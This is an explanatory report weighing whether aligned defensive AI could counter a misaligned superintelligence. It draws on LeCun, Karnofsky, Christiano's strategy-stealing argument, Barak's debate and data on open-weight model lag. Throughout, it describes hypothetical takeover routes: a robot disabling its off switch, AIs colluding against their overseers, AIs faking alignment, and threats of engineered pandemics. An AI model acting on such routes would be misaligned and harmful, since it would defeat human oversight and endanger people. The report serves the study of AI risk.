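# Aligned defensive AI as a counterweight to a misaligned superintelligence

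## The reply and the assumptions it needs

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. An AI system is aligned if it pursues what the people it works for intend, even when they cannot check, and misaligned if it does not. Some researchers fear that a misaligned superintelligence would take power for its own ends and that people could not stop it. In Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists some ways it might do this: breaking into software across the world, manipulating people, amassing wealth, developing weapons, and avoiding any attempt that humans might detect and stop. Humanity has so far prepared only for human attackers. Passwords, bank audits, police forces and armies work against opponents who are about as capable as the people on guard, think at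 about the same speed and cannot copy themselves.

A common reply is that the attacker will not be the only powerful AI. In the strongest version of this reply, by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, governments, companies and private people will be running many other AI systems of nearly the same ability, and most of those systems will do what their owners want. Some will be defensive AI, meaning systems that people use to prevent, detect or stop harm by other AI systems. They will have repaired the weak points in the world's software before the attacker looks for them, and they will help people fight back if it attacks anyway. On this view, humans will never have to face a superintelligence unaided.

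The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who has written on power-seeking AI, adds that a misaligned superintelligence would face a world that other AI had already strengthened. Estimates of its chances based on today's computer security and medicine will therefore be too high. However, the same progress also gives an attacker more to seize, such as automated laboratories and factories that run on software, so the estimates should be lowered only so far.

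### Who has made the reply

The reply's best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded AMI Labs. In September 2019 he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an opinion piece against the fear of an accidental AI takeover, and other researchers argued with them in the public comments. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the case for worry with a toy decision problem. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is a small probability that a human will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. The robot's best policy includes pressing the button, although nobody gave it any wish for power or survival.

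LeCun gave five answers. Four were that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee, that only a very foolish designer would leave out safeguards, that designers could add new terms to the objective when bad behaviour appeared, and that any machine remains open to physical attack. The fifth was the reply in its simplest form. He argued that a second machine, built solely to neutralise the first, "will win every time, if given similar amounts of computing resources", because specialised machines always beat general ones.

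The argument from specialisation is weak. Specialisation helps when the task is narrow and known beforehand. A machine that has to neutralise a superintelligence must be ready for hacking, fraud, persuasion and whatever else its opponent may try, so its task is about as broad as the opponent's abilities. A defender can specialise in guarding one data centre or one kind of software, but then people need a great many defenders.

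The other participants raised a different objection, which was that the defenders could themselves be dangerous. Zador had suggested "protector robots" at least as well armed as the coffee robots, and Russell called his solution "frankly terrifying". Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, took Russell to mean that the protectors would carry weapons and could themselves be misaligned. LeCun answered that defensive AI would resemble the police more than the military and would have jurisdiction only over AI systems, not humans. When Bengio worried that future systems might foil human attempts to set their objectives, LeCun replied that people could build similarly powerful AI to set the objectives for them. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, a method in which one network produces images or other data while a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from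 real ones. Bengio, who had helped to invent the method, objected that learned critics of this kind tend to have biases, and that a generator trained against a fixed critic converges on a single kind of output. The analogy therefore suggests a weakness in defensive AI, because an attacker with time to study an unchanging system may find an attack it does not stop.

In January 2024 LeCun gave TIME his slogan for this view, "my good AI against your bad AI". He was also arguing for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because he thought wide access speeds up progress and keeps bad actors behind. Asked about a human who deliberately gives an AI the goal of domination, he said that smarter, good AIs would take it down as police or armies would. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open-source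 AI. LeCun replied that many Americans own powerful weapons although the police hold a legal monopoly. The comparison supports him only if the good AIs together are more powerful than the bad ones, which is the point in dispute. He also now assumed that the good AIs would be smarter, whereas in 2019 he had required only that they have similar computing resources.

LeCun gave the reasons for his confidence two months later, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He said many groups will develop superintelligence gradually, rather than one person discovering a secret and turning on a machine. Some groups will make systems that are controllable and safe, and people can use these against any system that goes rogue. He also argued that people with bad aims will not have better technology than everyone else, because breakthroughs spread fast. After the Go-playing program AlphaGo,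 he said, others reproduced the result within three months. As an example, he said a foreign government's propaganda AI would never reach a voter, because it would have to get past the voter's own AI assistant, which would be at least as smart and would treat the message as spam. Lex Fridman, the host, raised the example of nuclear weapons, where it mattered a great deal who built them first. LeCun rejected the parallel because he expects continuous progress in AI.

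Rapid spread is a good reason to doubt that a monopoly would be permanent, but a weaker reason to expect that defenders would be ready for an attack. Three months is a short delay for a commercial rival but a very long one for a hospital whose systems are already under attack, and attackers also get whatever spreads to defenders.

Karnofsky's version is more cautious and uses defensive AI at an earlier stage. He calls it "AI checks and balances" and considers it one of three hopes for avoiding disaster, along with reading the internal workings of AI systems and deliberately limiting what they can do. He compares humans to an eight-year-old who has inherited a company and must hire an adult to run it, when some of the candidates are manipulative. The child cannot judge the candidates directly but might get them to evaluate one another. In practice, some AI systems would criticise the plans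 of others, audit their behaviour at random, or look for security holes and patch them.

Cold Takes argues that training could give a defensive AI system a reason to report the holes it finds instead of saving them for later use. A general system with an unintended aim might keep quiet about a weakness until it had collected enough others to exploit. A system rewarded only for finding and patching holes gains more by revealing one than by almost anything else it can do. Developers could also train several such systems and reward each for finding holes the others overlooked, so that none could count on its rivals to stay silent. This mechanism is real, but it works through reward in training, and Karnofsky's larger worry is that training gives systems aims their developers did not intend. He says the whole arrangement could also fail if the AI systems coordinated against the humans, or if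 their disputes became too hard for humans to referee. He declines to side with anyone who puts the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%.

In 2026 the reply is close to an industry position. *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* (Bomey and Sabin, 2026) reports that executives and researchers call more AI the surest answer to rogue agents. LeCun himself now emphasizes containment. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him blaming such incidents on "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test their systems. If he is right, better containment would have prevented these incidents, and defensive AI is a backup.

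### Six assumptions

The reply assumes that a misaligned superintelligence will meet aligned AI of about its own ability, and that AI of that ability can stop it. AISafety.info's *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* gives two requirements for the plan. People must learn to align a defensive AI reliably, which they do not yet know how to do, and that AI must keep a strong strategic advantage over any unaligned one. "Strategic advantage" is a broad term, so to make the reply easier to assess, this report divides it into six assumptions: parity, timely delivery, trust, independence, coverage and authority.

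*Parity* means that the defenders' best usable model is about as capable as the attacker's. A model that its developer withholds, or one that refuses security work, is not usable and protects nobody. The capability lag is how far the defenders' best usable model is behind the attacker's, measured in time. The lag that defenders can tolerate depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how much a defender must spend, relative to an attacker, to stop the attack. The balance may favor attackers in biology because, as AISafety.info points out, infecting people might be much easier than curing them. Parity also depends on the alignment tax, which is the extra cost, or the loss of speed or capability, that comes from making an AI aligned and keeping it aligned. Paul Christiano and Boaz Barak have offered arguments about whether parity, once achieved, would be enough.

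*Timely delivery* means that the fielding delay, the time between having a capable model and having its protection in place, is shorter than the time the attacker needs. A laboratory's model may find a flaw in hospital software in an afternoon, but the hospital stays exposed until somebody installs the repair. Bomey and Sabin add that some security teams already struggle to keep up with changing threats and decide what to buy.

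*Trust* requires that the defending AI be aligned and that people have good grounds for believing it is. An aligned system does no good if nobody dares to use it, and a misaligned one that people rely on is worse than none, because they have given it access to the systems it is supposed to guard. Good behaviour so far is weak evidence of alignment. Karnofsky compares the problem to that of King Lear, who had to use his daughters' behaviour while he still held power to judge how they would treat him once they had power over him.

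*Independence* means that the defending systems do not all fail, or all change sides, at once. Developers usually make many finished AI systems by further training one pretrained network, called the base model, and systems with a common origin may share blind spots. If two monitors each miss one attack in ten, both will miss the same attack only one time in a hundred if their misses are independent, but one time in ten if they have the same blind spot, in which case the second monitor adds nothing. Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than independent failures would. Collusion differs from correlated failure in that the AI systems cooperate with each other against the wishes of the people they work for.

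An attacker can choose where to strike, so the defence needs *coverage*, meaning it has to protect every target whose loss would be catastrophic, including those whose owners have little money for security or little interest in it. LeCun's filtering assistant protects only the people who have one.

*Authority* means that laws, institutions and owners allow the defending AI to do what the defence requires, quickly enough. Disabling a stranger's computers in another country is controversial, unlike patching one's own server. The police in LeCun's comparison act under warrants and courts, which have no counterpart yet for AI. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has raised objections of this kind. Giving the AI more freedom to act also increases the harm it could do if trust in it is misplaced.

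None of the six assumptions has to hold perfectly, and strength in one can sometimes offset weakness in another. Suppose stopping an attack on a network takes three times the resources the attacker spends on it. Defenders with ten times the attacker's resources can hold that network, perhaps even with somewhat weaker models. But if they must fully guard four such networks because they can't tell which one the attacker will choose, they need twelve times its resources, which is more than they have. The reply should therefore be judged by how large a lead a given set of defences needs, and over what kind of attacker. A lack of trust is the hardest weakness to offset. More computing power doesn't help, because running a thousand copies of a defender that secretly serves other ends adds a thousand attackers. People can reduce the amount of trust they need by giving the defending AI narrow tasks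 whose results they can check.

### One dominant attacker or many similar AIs

Much of the disagreement comes from two different pictures of the attacker. In one, a single system pulls far ahead of all others, perhaps within weeks. The defenders then lack parity from the start and can hope to succeed only through earlier preparation, greater numbers, or targets that are easy to defend. In the other, many AI systems have similar strength, and a rogue one is never more than slightly ahead.

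LeCun still argues from the second picture. In *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 박 (2026) reports that LeCun told journalists in Seoul in October 2026 that AI evolves gradually and in many fields, so no AI with superhuman powers can suddenly appear and rule humanity. If he is right about the pace, parity becomes much more plausible, but the other five assumptions do not follow.

Gradual progress makes some of these assumptions harder to meet. In a world of many similar AIs, the attacker may be a large share of them acting together. Karnofsky notes that even AIs no more capable than humans could come to outnumber people, because companies would deploy them throughout the economy and they could copy themselves. Gradual progress also does not guarantee that a method of control will keep working. Karnofsky thinks checks and balances might succeed for years while developers build more capable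 systems, until those systems are so strange to us that the old methods fail. Slower progress gives people more chances to notice this if the failures are visible, but he fears they could be silent.

The defending AIs may have to coordinate closely to beat a strong attacker, and AISafety.info observes that such a coalition could end up with uncontested power. It would then be a singleton, meaning a single decision-maker at the top of the world with no rival. A singleton might suppress misaligned AI permanently, but it would have no counterweight, which is a poor result for anyone who expected powerful AIs to hold each other in check.

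## Why equal capability might be enough

Suppose defenders achieve parity, so that people own aligned AI systems as capable as the attacker. Those people could also have found any plan the attacker thinks of, and they could carry it out for their own benefit. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) proposes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. The influence is flexible in that the humans can decide later how to use it, which they need because they do not yet know what they want in the long run.

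The name comes from a proof technique in game theory, in which one player uses the strategy that the other player would have used. Christiano imagines that an aligned AI finds good plans by a procedure that works as well as its rival's, rather than by watching the rival and imitating it.

### Ninety-nine groups against one AI

In Christiano's example, an unaligned AI has 1% of the world's resources and humans have the other 99%. The humans divide into 99 groups, each with 1%, and each group seeks influence as effectively as the AI does. Each group then differs from the AI only in what it will eventually do with the influence it gains, so all 100 parties can expect an equal share of 1%, and the humans together can expect 99%.

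The mathematics comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In her model, each player chooses an action, and these actions, together with an unknown fact about the environment, determine each player's share of a total. The shares are never negative and always add up to 1. The game is also symmetric, so players who swap actions swap shares, and no player has a built-in advantage. Taylor proves that if a coalition has at least (k−1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, and knows how its opponents choose their actions, it can expect at least (k−1)/k of the total whatever the unknown fact is. Setting k to 100 gives Christiano's 99%.

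To prove this, she splits the large coalition into k−1 groups, each the size of the opponent. Each group chooses its actions at random, with the same probabilities as the opponent and independently of the other groups. By symmetry, every group then has the same expected share as the opponent. These k equal shares cannot add up to more than 1, so the opponent's expected share is at most 1/k. Because the total is fixed, the large coalition gets the rest. This last step fails if players can destroy part of the total. The opponent would still get no more than 1/k, but the coalition might get nothing.

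The guarantee can also be smaller than the coalition's size suggests. Suppose five players each pick red or blue, and everyone who picked the more common colour pays a dollar, which the others divide equally. Two allies who pick different colours always make a profit between them. If the other three all pick blue, the ally on red collects four dollars and the ally on blue loses one. If the three split, one ally collects $1.50 and the other loses a dollar. If we convert the payoffs into shares of a fixed total, three players out of five can count on only half of it. This matters little for a side with 99% of the resources, because that side divides evenly into copies of its opponent, but it can matter for a side with a slim majority.

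A minority has no general guarantee. Taylor describes a game in which players pick a number and only those who match the majority's choice share the total. A majority that agrees on a random number takes almost everything, because outsiders can only guess. Equal capability therefore protects only the side that also has most of the resources. But that side may do better than it would by copying alone because, as Christiano points out, a majority can often stop a minority from doing something harmful.

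Taylor also points out that in real life the best action depends on circumstances, such as location. Defenders would therefore have to copy the attacker's way of turning circumstances into plans, and she does not find it obvious how to do that. Christiano's version avoids this problem by assuming an equally good planner. He admits that there is no clean argument for his assumption, but he considers it plausible because most ways of gathering resources work for anyone, so an aligned AI can do just what an unaligned one does and put the money into a different bank account.

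### Where the symmetry fails

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail, and he considers alignment the most important. If people can build smart AIs but not aligned ones, then building a smarter AI helps only those who want what such AIs happen to want. The unaligned side can then use kinds of thinking that humans cannot safely use. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on Christiano's post, was unsure how the world would get to the 99% starting point. In the scenarios he usually worries about, people deploy AIs without solving alignment, and unaligned AIs end up with most of the resources. He thought the starting point could arise if progress were gradual and people had mostly solved alignment, but someone still built an unaligned AI by accident or out of malice. The argument therefore largely assumes that the defensive AIs can be trusted, which has yet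 to be shown.

AIs may also cooperate better than humans. If their values are easy to state precisely, they can agree on an explicit compromise and pool their resources. Humans who want to keep their options open have to set up a way to govern whatever they produce jointly. Christiano expects lotteries, voting and fair division to remove most of this disadvantage.

Other exceptions arise because human values are harder to serve. Effective institutions that pursue measurable short-term targets may be easier to build than ones that pursue what people care about. Values also change between generations, which Christiano calls the most obvious historical failure of strategy stealing, though he worries less about it than about AI. And people want many things besides influence over the distant future. If people have 99 units of resources and the AI has one, but people invest only a tenth of theirs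 in that influence while the AI invests everything, the AI can expect about 9% of the influence instead of 1%.

Christiano thinks this would be a one-time loss, and that a majority might recover some of it by taxing savers. A lasting difference in growth would do far more damage. If an AI started with 1% of all resources and doubled them every year, while humans' resources grew by half each year, the AI would catch up in about sixteen years. An AI could grow faster like this if it had no scruples about how it acquired resources. Christiano says strong human scruples probably do violate the assumption, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous.

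Humans can also be manipulated. If an AI's task is to do whatever a certain person wants, an attacker can redirect it by changing what that person wants. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but many would not accept such limits. Some values may be easier to spread than others. If a simple ideology is more persuasive than a complicated set of human concerns, its supporters can use persuasion in a way that their opponents cannot copy.

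### Deference and scruples

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, argued in the comments that the approach contains a conflict. Many alignment proposals aim for a corrigible AI, one that lets people correct it or shut it down and respects their judgment. But people make mistakes, and an AI that defers to those mistakes will do worse than one that simply pursues a goal with superhuman skill. Dai gave the example of playing chess against a superhuman AI, where he might know that his opponent was gaining a better position but could do nothing about it unless he handed every move to his own AI that played only to win.

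Christiano answered that an AI can defer to people without following their ideas about tactics. He has in mind an instruction like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" rather than "start a car company". The AI would work out for itself which resources were worth having. If the user expects the resources that rival AIs are gathering to prove more useful, then by the user's own standards the AI should gather the same ones.

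Dai suspected that Christiano was relying on narrow preferences to argue that the AI would be safe and on much broader ones to argue that it could compete. Christiano replied that he meant what people would want on reflection, including to stay in control, and not just what they say at the moment. This answers the chess example, but the user now relies on plans that he or she may not understand, and has to trust that the AI knows what staying in control means. Christiano agreed that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, and said that the main way to fail is to build one that isn't. A deferential defender may therefore still be able to compete, but one that competes well requires more trust than one whose every step people can check.

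In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith doubts that good values would compete on equal terms even if people had solved technical alignment. He separates this worry from the more familiar one about wasteful races. In an arms race, all sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so a binding agreement would help everyone. Such an agreement doesn't help against an opponent that values the harmful behaviour for its own sake. His extreme case is a "locust-like" AI whose only goal is to expand and consume. It might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, which even an AI with the goal of turning the galaxy into paperclips would not do.

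Carlsmith's locust case is about the very long run and has little bearing on whether a hospital network survives an attack, but several of his other examples matter much sooner. Good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or steal, may stop to reflect where others rush ahead, and have fragile human bodies to protect. Carlsmith concedes that his case is "a little cheat-sy", since he can pick whichever rival values would beat good ones, and real competitors may have weaknesses of their own. He still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of control over competition, such as preventing people from creating locust-like agents, and the power needed to enforce this frightens him.

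### Conflicts that destroy value

The most serious gap in the copying argument is that a real conflict can destroy what the two sides are fighting over. Humans have to stay alive to enjoy their share, or even to decide what to do with it. An AI that cares only about paperclips does not need them alive. It could threaten to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems people depend on. The 99 human groups might have the same weapon, but using it would kill their own members and leave the AI unharmed. Christiano adds that the asymmetry could instead favor humans, because machines depend on complex infrastructure that people can damage.

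A threat may succeed without anyone carrying it out. Christiano imagines that 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The other 99% cannot credibly make the same threat, since they would be destroying what they value. If the majority would lose all 99 of its units by refusing a real threat, giving in and keeping 50 is the better bet only if it thinks the minority is at least about 50% likely to act. If giving in would leave the majority with 90, it becomes the better bet once that probability passes about 9%. An attacker therefore has a reason to make modest demands and repeat them. The majority might refuse every demand to discourage further ones, but this deters only an attacker that would itself lose something by carrying out the threat. Christiano is unsure how severe the problem is but could imagine it being a big one.

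In a comment on Christiano's post, Lukas Finnveden sorted the exceptions and traced this problem to the fixed total in Taylor's theorem. He noted that small groups also gain when everyone shares a danger, because a party with 1% of the world has little reason to spend resources on preventing a catastrophe but benefits as much as anyone when the majority does. Dai added that some humans want everyone dead, for example to end suffering, and could build AIs with that aim. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage.

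Against an opponent like this, defenders need ways to survive the particular harm it can do or to stop it before it acts, and they gain nothing by having the same weapons. How many resources this defense takes depends on the offense-defense balance.

### Barak's argument from relative power

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, thinks a balance of capability is enough for humanity to survive an unaligned superintelligence. His main example in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) is North Korea, which may have more than 50 nuclear bombs. It might have ruled the world 200 years ago with its present weapons, but today it is poor and isolated. Barak concludes that the damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its relative rather than absolute power. He accepts that humanity would be doomed if only one superintelligence existed and it wanted to destroy us.

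Barak measures intelligence roughly in units of computing power and divides its uses into attack, defence and neutral, profit-making work. The world is fairly orderly now because police forces, armies and other protectors have far more resources than criminals and terrorists. AI will make both sides more effective, perhaps not equally, but Barak argues that the attacker's advantage cannot be infinite. He also expects the resources needed for an attack to rise steeply with its size, because killing a thousand people at once is harder than killing the same number in many small attacks. He thinks more intelligence might even have prevented some attacks, because the planners of Pearl Harbor and 9/11 would have called them off if they had predicted the results better.

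North Korea is an awkward example for him. It is too weak to rule the world, but other countries have not disarmed it, partly because of its weapons. Other states can also deter its leaders because they want to survive, but deterrence may not work on an AI that has copies elsewhere or does not care about surviving. The example supports the claim that a dominated attacker cannot take over, but it is weaker evidence about whether such an attacker can do terrible harm.

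Barak's division also shows why a large share of computing power may not be enough. Suppose unaligned AIs have 1% of the world's computing power and use all of it for attack, while everyone else uses a tenth of theirs for defense. Defense then gets only 9.9 times as much computing power as attack, which is too little if the offense-defense balance strongly favors attack. Barak wants a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power to go to safety at all times.

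Barak rejects the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that civilization will be devastated by default once technology reaches some level. He argues that as long as aligned superintelligences dominate, they will discover dangerous technologies first and have time to prepare. He adds that governments showed during the COVID-19 pandemic how quickly they can impose harsh measures.

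Aaron Scher replied in the comment thread that superintelligent AI might pack a century of technological progress into about five years and produce many lethal technologies. Aligned AIs would have to find a defence against every one of them in time. Even a 95% chance of success against each of ten independent dangers would leave only a 60% chance of surviving them all. The dangers may not be independent, since a measure like better air filtering helps against many diseases at once, but Scher is right that defending against most of them is not enough. Barak objected that Scher's argument treats the attacker's advantage as infinite. Scher said the advantage need only exceed what a civilization can muster at the time. Asteroid defence, for example, requires finite resources, but more than anyone could have mustered in 1825.

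Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave the example of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. He guessed that about 50 experts set on causing maximum damage could in principle make them, and that most humans would probably die. Barak, who stresses that he is not a biologist, thought that 5,000 equally able defenders would have a good chance against 50 attackers. Greenblatt thought it could take more than 5,000 to keep deaths below 30%, partly because medicines for humans would not save plants. He also doubted that lockdowns would help much. Another commenter expected the bacteria to be too hard to make and possible to counter, so even the commenters who knew the subject better disagreed on the ratio.

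They also disagreed about how much the difficulty of killing everyone protects humanity. Barak guessed that destroying 99% of the population would be at least ten times as hard as destroying 90%. Greenblatt put the factor nearer two and noted that an AI could win without killing everyone. If it started with 0.1% of the world's resources and destroyed 99.95% of everyone else's, it would have about twice as much as the survivors combined. He still thinks people could win a war against a rogue AI, even one substantially more capable than humans, and that defence is not at a great disadvantage in the limit of technology. But some of the measures he has in mind are extreme, such as having everyone live inside high-security biological laboratories.

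Another commenter accepted most of Barak's conclusion for a world where many projects reach superintelligence together and most of their AIs are aligned, but did not expect that world. The commenter expected instead that a few projects will control most of the power, and that the most capable AIs at any given time will be misaligned because aligning them slows developers down. Barak answered that customers need AI that does what they ask, so companies have a commercial reason to spend more on alignment. The commenter replied that an AI which only pretends to be aligned would look as useful as an aligned one until it was too late.

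## How far the defenders' models may lag behind

Christiano and Barak both consider defenders whose AI is about as good as the attacker's. But some developers are ahead of others, and most people cannot use the best existing model. How much this hurts the defenders depends on where the attacker comes from and which models the defenders can get.

### Three gaps between models

In spring 2026 the leading developer was only slightly ahead of its rivals. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its data to the end of May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 159 points, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had 126. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the order of the four is in doubt. If one of these companies lost control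 of its model, the other three could use models of nearly the same strength against it.

These scores cover only models with enough public test results. Epoch AI notes that developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, describe one case from inside Anthropic. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders.

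The gap between internal and released models may be the most important one for defending against a misaligned superintelligence, but outsiders cannot reliably measure it because each company decides what to disclose. Such a system would probably exist inside a company before anyone outside could use a comparable model, so outside defenders would face an early attack with only the previous generation of models. The company might also have to rely on the previous generation, because its newest model would be the misaligned one.

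Researchers know much more about the gap between closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and open-weight models. This gap gives defenders time to prepare against a criminal who runs an open-weight model. But if the attacker is a rogue system from a leading company, the gap handicaps any defender who relies on open-weight models, such as a hospital that will not send patient data to an outside firm. Any delay before the company releases its best model adds to this gap. If the company keeps that model internal for three months, and open-weight models trail released ones by four, the hospital is seven months behind the attacker.

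### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model lagged behind the best model of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far and counted the days since the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated all the scores many times from randomly resampled test results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

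The 5% rule is generous, since an open-weight model can count as matching a rival that is probably better. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher best estimate, the lag grew to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Companies withhold some of their models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post from the team behind a private benchmark called WeirdML, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. But the post also mentions that private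 tests may overstate the gap, because people who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside providers, who may run them badly.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which directly measures the hacking ability of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Zhipu AI and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a leading closed model from five months earlier.

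AISI also tested the models on simulated networks. One test is a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates an overall lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025. AISI puts less weight on the network result because there were fewer tests, and a model may stall there through poor planning rather than poor hacking. The networks also had no active defenders. However, AISI may slightly underrate the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It draws no conclusions about abilities other than hacking.

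AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did not repeat it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading US models at building exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw. In September, Fasano and colleagues concluded that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks, as Mythos Preview could, about five months after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, reported that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The narrowing of the gap that AISI saw in July may have stopped, although AISI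 and Epoch AI use different tests.

The latest figures for the lag in general ability vary by model. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind.

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they measure it differently. AISI compares release dates, whereas Epoch AI averages the lag over every day, including the days between open-weight releases. Suppose a new open-weight model appears every four months and matches the best closed model from three months earlier. The lag is three months on release day and almost seven just before the next release, so the daily average is five.

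The difference in ability can also be large when the lag is short. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) points out that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. The difference was larger late in 2026. On a revised version of the index, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives Kimi K3.1 Pro 47 points and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, 65.

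Tom's Hardware expects the lag of Chinese models, many of them open-weight, to grow to as much as nine months. The United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia. American developers have also strengthened their protections against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Several Chinese laboratories deny that their progress came from distillation. If much of it did, their models were close behind partly because the leading developers had let them copy, and those developers can make copying harder.

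### What a lag of some months means

The difference in capability that results from a lag in time depends on how fast capability grows. If some measure of capability doubles every d months, a model that is L months behind scores lower by a factor of 2^(L/d), so a model d months behind has half the score.

People most often measure this with the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results to find the time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon has an even chance of finishing a task that takes a skilled person four hours, however long the model itself takes.

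In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that AI time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates from AISI and Anthropic are near four months. For hacking tasks alone, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of 5.7 months for models since 2024. The table shows how many times longer the leading model's horizon is than the lagging model's.

| Doubling time | 4 months behind | 7 months behind | 9 months behind |
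|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.6 | 5.3 | 8.4 |
| 4 months | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 5.7 months (hacking) | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

A time horizon 3.4 times as long does not make the attacker 3.4 times as strong. Models with horizons of two and seven hours will both nearly always complete a task that takes a person five minutes, and nearly always fail at one that takes a person a year. The longer horizon helps only with tasks in between. If the attack depends on such a task, the difference may be decisive, but otherwise it may not matter at all.

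A success rate of one half is also more useful to a side that can fail and try again. An attacker that succeeds half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, so a defender that stops each attempt only half the time will almost certainly lose. In hacking, the same horizon is therefore usually more useful to the attacker, unless a failed attempt exposes the attacker.

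More computing power can make up for some of the lag. In the hacking study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran the tasks it had failed, with a budget of 10 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), the horizon rose to 10.5 hours. This 3.4-fold increase equals seven months of progress at a four-month doubling time. Part of the gain comes from rerunning only the failed tasks, which can never lower the score. Still, defenders with an older model and a lot of computing power may do better than the table suggests.

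Older or weaker models can also be much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and, at advertised prices, $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the same money buys about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek. This helps when there are many tasks that the cheaper model can do, such as checking a million files for known kinds of mistake, but it doesn't help find a flaw that the cheaper model would not recognise in any number of attempts.

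### When AI speeds up AI research

The discussion of all these factors assumes that progress continues at about its present speed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain why it might speed up. AI systems could help to design better AI systems, which would then be better at designing the next ones. In the extreme case, this becomes an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. They warn that such an explosion could quickly give one state a decisive advantage over its rivals.

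A lead of a few months would then matter far more than it does today. Suppose the leader's AI makes its research ten times as fast, so that its capability doubles every 12 days instead of every four months. After four months at that speed, the leader has doubled its capability ten times, while a rival four months behind is only about to start speeding up. The lag is still four months, but the leader is now about 1,000 times as capable as the rival, up from twice as capable. If the rival then speeds up in the same way, it will catch up once the leader reaches some limit, so the lead is decisive only if the leader can use it to stop others from following.

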